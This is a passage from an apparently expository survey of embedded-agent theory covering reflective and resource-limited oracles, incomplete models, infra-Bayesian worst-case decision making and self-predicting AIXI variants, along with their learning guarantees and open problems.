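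Finding an equilibrium can also take a very long time. One method is to guess, for each query, whether the oracle always answers 0, always answers 1 or randomises, and then check whether some probabilities fit the guess. Ten queries give 59,049 combinations, and a hundred give about 5 × 10^47. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding even a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. In these problems, following a path is sure to lead to a solution, but the path may be exponentially long. Most complexity theorists expect that no fast general method exists, and a proof of this would also show that P differs from NP.

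An embedded agent would have two more difficulties with the finite oracle. First, someone has to know in advance every query that any machine in the set will make, because the guarantee fails if a machine makes even one other query. Second, solving the game requires working out what every machine would do under every possible sequence of answers, which takes more computing time than any of the machines has. The solver is then larger than the world it describes, as AIXI is.

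Alex Appel's *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, limits running time and does not require a fixed list of questions. Each query comes with a budget n, and the oracle has to be right about any machine that finishes within f(n) steps, where f(n) might be n² or n³. The scheme fails if machines can choose the budgets for their own queries. For example, a machine could simulate a slow program for n steps and, if the program hasn't stopped, ask the oracle what the machine itself would output with a budget of 2^n, then repeat the answer.

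Each copy of this machine stays within its own time limit, because simulating n steps and writing down the number 2^n both take little time. The oracle therefore has to be right about every copy. But the budgets grow from 10 to 1,024 and then to a number with 309 digits. If the program ever stops, however slow it is, some copy has a large enough budget to simulate it to the end, so the time limit doesn't prevent the first copy from getting the result with one query.

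Appel remedies this by requiring that budgets never increase along a chain of queries. Appel argues that consistent answers exist and are computable because only finitely many queries fit within a given budget. If a machine exceeds its limits, the oracle may give any answer.

Even with this rule, the oracle is very powerful. A calculation that uses 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states, or about 10^30, before it finishes. With the oracle, a machine can do a few steps of the calculation and then query the oracle for the output of a second machine that continues from there. The second machine does the same with a third, and the answer comes back along the chain. Appel compares this to a long line of people who each do a little work on a sheet of paper and pass it on. The first machine needs only enough time to do its own few steps and write one query.

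The oracle can also replace a long search. Suppose a puzzle consists of 100 yes-or-no choices. A machine can guess the choices at random and output 1 if the guess solves the puzzle. If a solution exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2^−100, and otherwise with probability 0. One query with a threshold of 2^−101 therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution. Appel calls the bounded oracle a step down from true omniscience, but an agent that uses it is still far more powerful than any real agent.

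The post is a sketch whose results took Appel about two hours. A commenter found the proof about memory unclear and wanted an upper limit on what such an oracle can compute. The commenter also thought the existence proof was likely to succeed but was not rigorous. Appel thought a version of AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, could probably use the bounded oracle, but left this for later. *Bounded Oracle Induction*, another forum post, used a bounded oracle to rebuild the logical induction algorithm. It started from the observation that the fixed-point theorem behind logical induction is a special case of the one behind reflective oracles.

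Appel's rule also keeps the agent only as powerful as its world. An agent with a budget of n can ask only about machines with budgets of n or less, and the oracle may be wrong about any machine that needs more. A real agent is surrounded by processes that take more steps than it can, so for most of its world it would have no guarantee that the oracle is right.

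## Learning when no hypothesis is fully true, 2017 to 2026

An agent that is weaker than its surroundings may still notice regularities in them. Take an endless string of bits, beginning perhaps 00 11 11 00 11, in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. No computable hypothesis is right about the whole string, so realizability fails for Solomonoff induction, yet half of the bits are trivial to predict. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon learn the pattern. They also give a practical version, in which a program receives images of characters, each followed by its label. A fairly simple rule may connect each image to its label even if no computable process chose the images.

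### How a Bayesian can miss the pattern

Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Under the second, every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In the actual string, 90 per cent of the odd-numbered bits are 1s and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it.

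The first hypothesis loses 1 bit on every pair, all of it on the odd bit. The second loses about 0.47 bits on each bit on average, or 0.94 per pair. After a thousand pairs the second is about 62 bits ahead, so the Bayesian becomes almost certain of it. She then expects a 1 with probability 0.9 even when the previous bit was a 0 and the next bit will repeat it. The first hypothesis predicted the even bits perfectly, but she favors the second because its total loss over odd and even bits is lower.

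A third hypothesis, which gives each odd bit a 90 per cent chance of being 1 and has each even bit repeat the one before it, would solve the problem for this string. Solomonoff induction includes such a hypothesis for every computable way of predicting the odd bits, so one might expect it always to learn the pattern. Hutter asked in 2004 whether it does, and experts failed to find an answer for six years.

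Whether the Solomonoff predictor learns the pattern can depend on whether its probabilities are normalised. The ordinary predictor's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 add up to less than 1, because some of the programs that fit the data print nothing more. A normalised version divides both probabilities by their sum, so that 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Lattimore and colleagues proved that if a computable rule makes infinitely many predictions about a string and all of them are right, the probability that the normalised version gives to the predicted bits tends to 1. For some strings that obey the copying rule, the ordinary version's probability for the correct even bit does not tend to 1.

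The counterexample uses the predictor's own probabilities to choose the odd bits. It starts with an empty string and a tiny threshold, such as one in a billion. Whenever the predictor gives more than this probability to the string so far followed by a particular bit, the other bit is added. Every step uses up at least a billionth of the available probability, so the process has to stop, and neither continuation then has a probability above the threshold. But a short program can carry out the process, so the finished string is far more probable than the threshold. Nearly all of its probability must therefore come from programs that print it and then get stuck. If every bit of such a string appears twice, programs that get stuck just before an even bit keep at least a fixed share of the weight, and that share isn't available to the correct bit.

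This failure is mild, since the ordinary predictor's probability for the correct bit stays above some fixed positive number, and dividing its probabilities by their sum fixes the problem. Lattimore and colleagues left two harder questions open: how fast the normalised version learns, and whether it can learn a rule that gives a probability for each even bit instead of determining it.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

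*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions over entire sequences, called an incomplete model. The copying rule corresponds to the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before. Some of these make the odd-numbered bits fair coin tosses, some make them all 1s, and some are uncomputable. The set is convex, meaning any weighted average of two distributions in it is also in it.

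In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained why a Bayesian can't do the same with a prior over the distributions in the set. The prior averages out to a single distribution, which again makes definite predictions about the odd bits. An agent can only work with distributions it has the computing power to handle, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that its world is simple enough for it to compute. An incomplete model lets the agent believe that one aspect of the world is simple and have no opinion about the rest.

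Kosoy's main theorem shows that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the next pair will match tends to 1, and so does its probability that the pair a hundred places later will match. The theorem gives no guarantee about the odd bits. They may even depend on the forecasts, as they would if an opponent read each forecast and then chose the bit with the lower forecast probability.

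Kosoy built the forecaster on the market from logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders. For every incomplete model there are gamblers whose bets pay off if the model is true. Suppose the forecaster gives a matching pair a probability of 80 per cent. A gambler that bets on the copying rule pays 80 cents for a bet that returns $1, so it gains 20 cents on every pair. The forecaster's probability has to rise, because no gambler with a limited budget can gain without limit. This gambler never bets on the odd bits, where the Bayesian's first hypothesis lost what it earned on the even ones.

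Incomplete models can also be probabilistic. One of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30 per cent of the time. The model specifies only that each reading has a probability of at least 10 per cent, whatever the sensor is observing.

Kosoy calls this setting partially realizable, because the true distribution must satisfy one of the models exactly. If the even bits repeated the odd ones only 99 per cent of the time, the copying rule would be false, and the forecaster would need a looser model, such as one that requires a match with probability at least 98 per cent. Partial realizability is a much weaker assumption than ordinary realizability, since an agent is far more likely to have one true but vague hypothesis than a complete description of its world. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyse how much computation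 the forecaster needs.

### Acting on the worst case

An agent with a set of distributions has no single expected reward to maximise, because each distribution may give a different value. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, proposed that the agent choose the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case its hypothesis allows. They imagine an adversary, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution in the set. If the agent has many such hypotheses, it takes the worst case within each one and averages these values, weighted by its prior.

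Suppose the agent can guess each bit before seeing it or pass. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns nothing, and passing earns 0.4. If the agent's only hypothesis is the copying rule, repeating the last bit guarantees 1 on every even bit. On an odd bit, the worst case for either guess is 0, because the hypothesis allows odd bits that always differ from the guess. The agent therefore passes on odd bits and guesses on even ones, which guarantees 1.4 per pair.

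Worst-case reasoning makes it harder to update on evidence. In an example from the 2020 post, the agent sees a fair coin land and then calls heads or tails. It does not know which of two environments it is in, and it has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it calls, but after heads it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. Calling tails after tails is clearly best, so the agent only has to decide what to call after heads.

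| Call after heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to call tails either way. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately. Calling heads earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and calling tails earns 0 and 1 respectively. Both calls have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

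Appel and Kosoy solve this by attaching a constant to each environment, equal to what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed the other way, multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The constant is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The agent also keeps the 0.5 probability it had given to heads. Calling heads is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while calling tails is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent still calls tails.

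An agent with a private coin, a source of random bits that the rest of the world can never observe or disturb, could do better. If it called heads a quarter of the time after seeing heads, it would expect 0.625 in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, partly because an embedded agent can't assume it has such a coin. A random number generator counts as part of the environment and may be biased or insecure. Agents with a reflective oracle, by contrast, depend on perfect private randomness in every game like Matching Pennies.

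### Predictors and other players

The same pessimism lets the agent deal with predictors it can't model. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 beside it. The agent's hypothesis allows any prediction, but gives the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. Experience never contradicts this hypothesis, because the predictor is always right. The worst case is therefore always a correct prediction, which gives the agent $1 million if it takes only the closed box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only the closed box.

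The method fails if nothing ever tests the prediction. In one variant, the box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box and cannot show that the prediction is wrong, so the infinite reward never applies. Kosoy acknowledged this limit in the AXRP interview.

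Kosoy also called reflective oracles "very fragile" as a basis for games, because the players have to agree in advance on which oracle they use. An infra-Bayesian player doesn't need this agreement because it doesn't need a complete model of anyone. Its pessimism is exactly right in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but in other games its guarantee can be weak. In the coordination game described earlier, a player can guarantee itself only 1/3 on average against every possible partner, which is what both players get in the worst of the three equilibria. To do better, it has to learn something about its partner, for example that she chooses 1 at least 90 per cent of the time. Kosoy expected such players to learn to play only strategies that are reasonable replies to other reasonable players, but had not proved it.

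### What these agents can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved how quickly an agent can learn which incomplete models are true. The agent makes a decision in each of T rounds, and its performance is compared with the best worst-case reward that a true model guarantees. If v is this reward per round, the regret is

T × v − (the agent's total expected reward),

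in the worst environment that the model allows. In the main cases that Appel and Kosoy study, regret grows roughly as the square root of T. If it is at most 10√T, for example, the agent falls short by at most 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds, and by at most 0.01 per round over a million.

An agent with low regret also benefits when its environment is not adversarial. Suppose the guessing game also satisfies a stronger model, in which the copying rule holds and each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6. Guessing 1 on each odd bit and then repeating the observed bit on the next even one guarantees an average reward of 1.6 per pair. If the agent has this model among its hypotheses, its average reward must eventually reach about 1.6, although the copying rule alone guarantees only 1.4.

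These results go further than anything known about how AIXI acts when its hypotheses are all false, and they need no oracle. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its bound even for small, fully listed sets of states. They also assume that every true model holds in every round, whatever the agent did before, so a mistake in one round can't reduce the reward available in the next. This assumption fails for a robot that can destroy itself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an experimental advantage over standard learning agents, though on the criterion that infra-Bayesian agents are designed to optimise.

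### Is the agent too cautious?

One objection is that planning for the worst makes an agent too cautious. If the odd bits are fair coin tosses, guessing would earn 0.5 on average, but an agent that knows only the copying rule always passes and earns 0.4. Kosoy replies that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. A hypothesis that gives each odd bit a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 of being 1 would let the agent learn that guessing is worth at least 0.45. This is a good answer for any regularity that the agent's hypotheses cover. For other regularities, the agent gives up some reward in a harmless world in exchange for protection in a hostile one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which kind of world it is in.

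The forum post *infra bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* (2023) makes a more serious objection, about what the agent values. Suppose the agent thinks that each additional identical copy of a bad experience adds less badness than the last. Someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a person and has him tortured. The agent assumes the worst about places it has not observed, so it assumes they already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture. If badness grows as the square root of the number of copies, the first copy adds 1, but one more on top of a million adds only 0.0005. The agent does not assume hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good. It therefore accepts the offer. In general, such an agent acts as though nothing had negative value.

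A reply under the post points out that this requires an extra assumption, that anything at all might be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory meant for agents without a fixed boundary, makes that assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties. The reply concedes that nobody knows whether the assumption is necessary. The objection therefore doesn't refute worst-case reasoning in general, but it does affect the version that would have to replace the oracle as a model of embedded agents.

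Another commenter objects to the assumption that the unknown is always bad. Someone who guesses at random on a test with five options per question scores 20 per cent, while someone who deliberately picks wrong answers scores 0, so random interference would improve the second person's score. An agent that always expects disturbances to make things worse will misjudge any situation that an enemy has already made worse than chance.

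### The answer from the oracle's side

Kusum showed in 2026 that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn from incomplete models without changing Bayesian reasoning. Each of its hypotheses is still a single, complete distribution. The proof's comparison includes one more hypothesis, built from the predictor's own forecasts.

For the copying rule, this comparison hypothesis predicts with certainty that each even bit will repeat the one before, and it gives odd bits the same probabilities as the predictor does. The predictor is itself an oracle machine, so another oracle machine can calculate its forecasts to any precision and replace the ones for even bits. The comparison hypothesis is therefore in the class that the predictor dominates. By the bounded-loss guarantee, the predictor's total loss can exceed that of the comparison hypothesis by at most K + C bits, where K is the length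 of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule.

The predictor and the comparison hypothesis lose the same amount on odd bits, and the comparison hypothesis loses nothing on even bits, so the predictor's total loss on even bits is at most K + C bits, no matter how long the string is. If K + C is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, because it loses at least 1 bit each time. It can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times, because it loses at least 0.152 bits each time. The bound holds for every string that obeys the rule, including one whose odd bits an opponent has chosen to defeat the predictor.

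The Bayesian with two hypotheses failed because the hypothesis containing the copying rule predicted the odd bits worse than the other did. The comparison hypothesis can't do worse than the predictor on those bits because it copies the predictor's forecasts for them.

The bound also gives the kind of learning rate that Lattimore and colleagues asked about. If p is the predictor's probability for the correct bit, then 1 − p is at most the natural logarithm of 1/p. The probabilities the predictor gives to wrong even bits therefore add up to at most 0.693 × 100, or about 69, over the entire string. This answers their question for the predictor with a reflective oracle but not for normalised Solomonoff induction.

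### Intervals and calibration

Many incomplete models give a range for a probability. Suppose a computable model requires each even bit to repeat the last one with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Kusum's comparison hypothesis now moves each forecast to the nearest permitted value, so 0.5 becomes 0.7, 0.95 becomes 0.9, and 0.8 stays the same. If the true probability is within the range, moving an outside forecast into the range always brings it closer to the truth, so on average the comparison hypothesis does better than the predictor whenever it changes a forecast. Since its total advantage is bounded, the predictor's forecasts can't stay outside the range.

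Let d be the distance from a forecast to the permitted range, which is 0 if the forecast is inside it. Kusum proves that the expected sum of d² over the whole sequence is at most (K + C) × 0.693 / 2. If K + C is 100, the expected sum is at most about 35. Each forecast that misses the range by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 3,500. With probability 1, d tends to 0. The range can be a single number, so the result also covers rules that give an exact probability for each even bit. This answers the other question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, again only for the predictor with an oracle. A further version covers events that depend on several future bits, such as whether the next ten include a 1, and its bound grows with the number of bits.

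Calibration follows from the same idea and doesn't require any model to be true. Suppose the predictor often assigns a 1 a probability of 60 per cent, but 1s come up 70 per cent of the time on those occasions. A comparison hypothesis that assigns 65 per cent whenever the predictor assigns 60 would gain about 0.023 bits per forecast on average. After about 4,300 such forecasts it would be 100 bits ahead and still gaining, which dominance rules out. Kusum proves that if infinitely many forecasts fall well within a range such as 60 to 70 per cent, the proportion of 1s on those occasions approaches that range. Forecasts near the ends of the range get less weight in this proportion.

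This holds for every sequence, so it removes one of the failures that Demski and Garrabrant list for Bayesians whose hypotheses are all false. The gambler who believed that a fair coin must land heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time was miscalibrated because neither of her hypotheses could correct her forecasts. A predictor with a reflective oracle always has hypotheses that correct its forecasts.

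### Why the predictor has to be in its own class

These results require more than dominance. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor dominates every computable distribution but can still fail on the copying rule. Its class lacks the comparison hypothesis, which must copy the predictor's forecasts on the odd bits, because a program can only approach those forecasts in the limit. Lattimore and colleagues needed an entirely different proof for the normalised version, and it covers only rules that predict bits with certainty. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's class includes the predictor itself and every computable revision of its forecasts.

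Kusum also shows that one can choose the predictor so that its class contains exactly the distributions that a program could calculate from its forecasts. The construction uses the forecasts for a special list of histories to encode every hypothesis, and changes at most one forecast along any actual sequence.

Self-reference therefore lets a predictor detect and correct its own errors, as well as predict other agents. Kosoy's forecaster does this another way, converging with the help of gamblers who react to its forecasts. It handles every kind of convex set that meets some technical conditions, while Kusum's theorems cover computable ranges for the probabilities of particular events. However, Kusum's bounds limit the predictor's total error, and they apply to a single predictor that doesn't need a list of incomplete models in advance.

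These results require the oracle. The bound depends on the length of the copying rule's description, not on the time needed to compute it. If each even-numbered bit were instead the result of a computation that ran for a billion years, the predictor would learn the rule just as quickly and apply it at once. Kusum's results therefore weaken the objection that the oracle's user needs a completely true hypothesis, but they rely fully on logical omniscience.

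These results also concern only prediction. Suppose an agent can press a button, and the true rule is that the next bit repeats the previous one whenever the agent presses it. If the agent never presses the button, the rule never makes a prediction, and the bound on the predictor's loss holds whatever the agent believes about pressing. A dogmatic prior can therefore still keep the agent from ever pressing the button.

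## Later oracle models of embedded agents, 2023 to 2026

An agent's history contains both its actions and its observations. AIXI predicts only the observations and chooses the actions by planning. Since 2023, researchers have developed several versions of AIXI that also predict their own actions. Most of them use a reflective oracle or something like it, so the four objections to the oracle also apply to them, except where a new design removes one.

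### An agent that predicts itself

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule that turns its history into its next action. It updates the first set on its percepts (observations and rewards) and the second on its actions. It estimates how much reward would follow each action if its self-model chose all the later ones, and takes the action with the highest estimate instead of searching through plans.

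Wyeth and colleagues compare Self-AIXI to a common method in machine learning. A program that plans by searching a tree of possible futures can train a second model to imitate the results, then use that model to narrow later searches. Self-AIXI omits the tree search, but Meulemans and colleagues explain how it may still end up planning far ahead. At first the agent looks one step ahead. Once its self-model has learned to predict the resulting choices, looking one step beyond the self-model amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

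This works only if the self-model learns the agent's actual policy, so that policy must be among those the agent considers possible. Catt and colleagues assumed this but gave no example of a set of policies for which it holds. This is the grain of truth problem with the agent as its own opponent. Wyeth and colleagues solved it in 2025 with the same class of oracle-machine policies that they use for several players. The oracle thus guarantees realizability for the agent's own policy, but the environment must still be among the agent's other hypotheses.

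Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI also assumes, roughly, that an unusual action won't lead to situations where the self-model's choices are much further from optimal than they are on the agent's usual path. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this condition, apart from a few exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment and a simplicity prior for which the agent's choices never converge to the ones that are best given its own beliefs. This happens with any oracle, even though the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Agents that look further and further ahead as time passes avoid the failure, but they have to do the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to make unnecessary.

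### One predictor for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI's beliefs are still dualistic, because it uses its actions to update its beliefs about its policy but not about its environment. The most direct alternative is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history as one sequence, so that a single hypothesis has to explain both the actions and the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with this predictor "joint AIXI". They note that researchers usually assumed it would fail but had not proved it.

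The predictor considers only processes that an ordinary program can generate. Joint AIXI's choices are not such a process, so realizability fails and the predictor may have trouble learning. Wyeth and Hutter therefore suppose that an adversary chooses the actions and ask whether the predictor can still learn how the environment responds.

Joint AIXI's predictor can fail even in a trivial environment. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same digit as its reward. If we write the history as a string of bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. Lattimore and colleagues studied this copying rule, and their counterexample applies here too. For some sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the rewards falls to zero. AIXI's own predictor takes the actions as given and has the copying environment among its hypotheses,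 so the total probability it assigns to the rewards stays above a fixed positive number.

Normalising the joint predictor, so that its probabilities add up to 1, removes the failure in every deterministic environment that never stops responding. The predictor's probability for the correct percept then tends to 1 whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make its predictor fail, so they have proved only that the usual guarantee is missing, not that the agent behaves badly.

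A reflective oracle restores the guarantee, because the agent's actions then come from a process that is one of its own hypotheses. Kusum's 2026 result on partly true rules implies that a predictor with the oracle would learn the copying environment even if an adversary chose the actions. So the oracle is useful to a single agent that has no opponents to predict.

### The case for unbounded embedded agents

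Wyeth took up unbounded embedded agents in July 2025, after making little progress on agents with limited computing power. In one attempt, Wyeth had imagined an AIXI-like agent that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoning engine, but the adviser was so powerful that it left little of interest to study. Wyeth also thinks a complete theory of limited embedded agents is a lot to ask for, because it would solve nearly every problem in designing a superintelligent AI except alignment.

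Wyeth uses a game devised by Nate Soares to separate the problems of embedded agents that depend on limited computation from those that do not. An agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI cannot handle this game because it does not account for the heat its thinking produces. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation to AIXI that controls its own calculations would learn that some of them lead to heat, as it would learn any other regularity. In a better version of the game, overheating makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not choose. AIXI would never learn to expect this, because it plans its actions and does not predict them. Faster hardware would not solve this problem, just as it would not help the robot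 in the irradiated room.

Wyeth also gives the main reason to distrust this approach. In a world with limited computation, every agent is limited too, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing". The worry is serious for any conclusion that depends on the agent's unlimited power, but less so for the corruption of actions, since a limited robot makes the same mistake for the same reason. However, a model with fewer idealisations may be less useful. In the most extreme of Orseau and Ring's models, the agent is just a pattern of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

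Wyeth's proposed agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its whole history with a reflective oracle and chooses one action at a time. For each action, it estimates the reward that will follow, given what it expects itself to do afterwards. Suppose crossing the irradiated room is worth 1 if the robot behaves as intended and 0 otherwise, the radiation disrupts it 60 per cent of the time, and going round is worth 0.7. AIXI values crossing at 1 every time, while self-reflective AIXI learns that crossing is worth 0.4 and goes round.

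Wyeth argues that this agent's choices become nearly optimal in the long run if oracle machines can compute the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption. The argument also requires that the corruption always leave every action some fixed chance of happening. As Wyeth admits, this condition supplies the exploration that agents with dogmatic priors lack, without the agent having to choose it.

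The oracle also makes it less important whether an agent starts with dualistic beliefs. Wyeth compares the product of Self-AIXI's two predictors with the single joint predictor, and shows that each gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore learn, at least approximately, that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. Without the oracle, the starting beliefs matter much more, as the failure of joint AIXI's predictor shows.

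### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later actions may not trust itself to carry out a plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to Appel, an agent is on one island and would prefer to be on another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to drown. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.9 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it would swim, jumping in is worth only 0.8, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

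AIXI would jump straight in because it treats swimming as its own later choice. But the same confidence would lead it back into the irradiated room. Wyeth concludes that an agent seems to face a trade-off between trusting its future self and recognising that the world may interfere with that self.

Wyeth tried to prove that moderate self-trust is enough to make an agent nearly optimal in a deterministic environment. The proposed theorem required the agent to be sufficiently sure that it would keep choosing by its present rule, but not to assume in advance that its choices are good. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it would not take. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and does not believe it is true as stated, although cooperative oracles might repair it.

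In the swimmer example, the agent can be sure of its own rule on the island and still know little about what it would do in the water. If it is almost certain that the rule keeps it on shore, jumping in would be strong evidence that it is not following the rule. Its expectations about its behavior in the water would then come from its other hypotheses, however improbable they were at the start, and some of these may predict that it sinks.

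A similar difficulty arises if the agent reads its own source code. It then becomes nearly certain of its next action, so its estimates for all other actions depend on events it considers almost impossible. These estimates are always defined because the predictor never gives a finite history probability zero, but Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave. The 2015 model avoided this problem of untaken actions by having the modeller supply their outcomes. Self-reflective AIXI has to learn these outcomes, and the oracle does not provide a method for doing so.

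Wyeth regards reflective oracles as a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. This leaves out agents weaker than their surroundings, so the third objection still applies. Wyeth accepts that the theory must eventually move beyond this idealised setting.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, a Google team that includes Hutter, published a more developed theory of agents that predict themselves. Each hypothesis in the theory is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. A universe may contain other agents, which may have beliefs about the original agent.

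The agent updates its beliefs about universes on its own actions as well as its percepts, so an action can be evidence about what other agents will do, even if the agents don't influence each other. This holds for AI systems that come from the same base model, animals that share genes, and agents with separate origins that arrive at the same solution to a problem.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this similarity by comparing the agent's probability for a universe with the probability it would have if policy and environment were independent. Suppose the agent gives a policy and an environment a probability of 10 per cent each, and the universe that combines them 8 per cent. If the two were independent, that universe would have a probability of only 1 per cent. The degree of similarity is the logarithm of the ratio of 8 per cent to 1 per cent, log₂(8), or 3 bits.

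A preference for simple universes links policies to environments without any special assumption. If a program takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 100 bits, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 200. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the usual simplicity priors always produce such links, and that for some pairs the degree of similarity is arbitrarily large.

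The agent chooses by estimating its expected reward conditional on taking each action. This is evidential decision theory, whereas the 2015 model used causal decision theory.

### Cooperating with a copy

Meulemans and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two copies of an agent play one round. Each believes the other will make the same move, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and both cooperate. They never see evidence against this belief, because their moves do match.

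This is an example of a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's beliefs need to be right only about what actually happens, as in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, but here they cover the agent itself as well as the others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that play in a repeated game approaches such an equilibrium if each agent's beliefs about universes contain a grain of truth and rule out no finite history. By contrast, two copies of the 2015 agent defect under every reflective oracle.

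The agents don't have to know at the start that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents play the game repeatedly and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to their having the same strategy, and otherwise assumes the other's strategy is drawn independently from the same prior. Defecting gains 1 if the other player is independent and cooperating gains 1 if it is a copy, so an agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

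Let α be 0.2. Both agents defect in the first round, and the matching moves are evidence that they are copies. If half of the strategies, by prior weight, defect in the first round, the probability that they are copies rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3. If only 20 per cent defect in both of the first two rounds against a defector, the probability rises after the second round to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.56, and the agents cooperate from the third round onwards. If at least 25 per cent always defect against a defector, the probability never exceeds 1/2 and both agents defect forever.

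Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and the prior determines which one the agents reach. In the 2015 model, the oracle determined it. Using the prior is an improvement, because there are reasons to consider some priors more reasonable than others. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

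A dualistic agent can behave in the same way if it also has to learn the rules of the game. If it gives probability α to an environment that copies its moves, it begins to cooperate under the same condition on α. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, but it never observes anything that contradicts this. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the subjective equilibria of dualistic and embedded agents are equivalent in this wider setting. The embedded agent's advantage is that its belief is natural, whereas an environment that happens to copy moves looks like an arbitrary addition to the dualistic agent's prior.

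The wider setting also permits far too many equilibria. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Dogmatic beliefs, like those that kept the Matching Pennies players to their routines, are enough. Meulemans and colleagues say agents need to explore to correct such beliefs, but they leave adapting methods like Thompson sampling to their theory for later work.

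They also define an embedded equilibrium that does not depend on each agent's private beliefs. All the agents share one probability distribution over how their policies might be related, and each uses it to judge what the others would do if it acted differently. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium under a suitable distribution. However, someone has to supply the distribution from outside, much as the modeller supplied the outcomes of untaken actions in 2015.

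### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence theorems assume that the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. This is a stronger requirement than usual, because the true universe includes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing the agent's prior changes how it acts, and therefore which universe is the true one. They meet the requirement in two ways, with a reflective oracle and with a new device called the reflective universal inductor.

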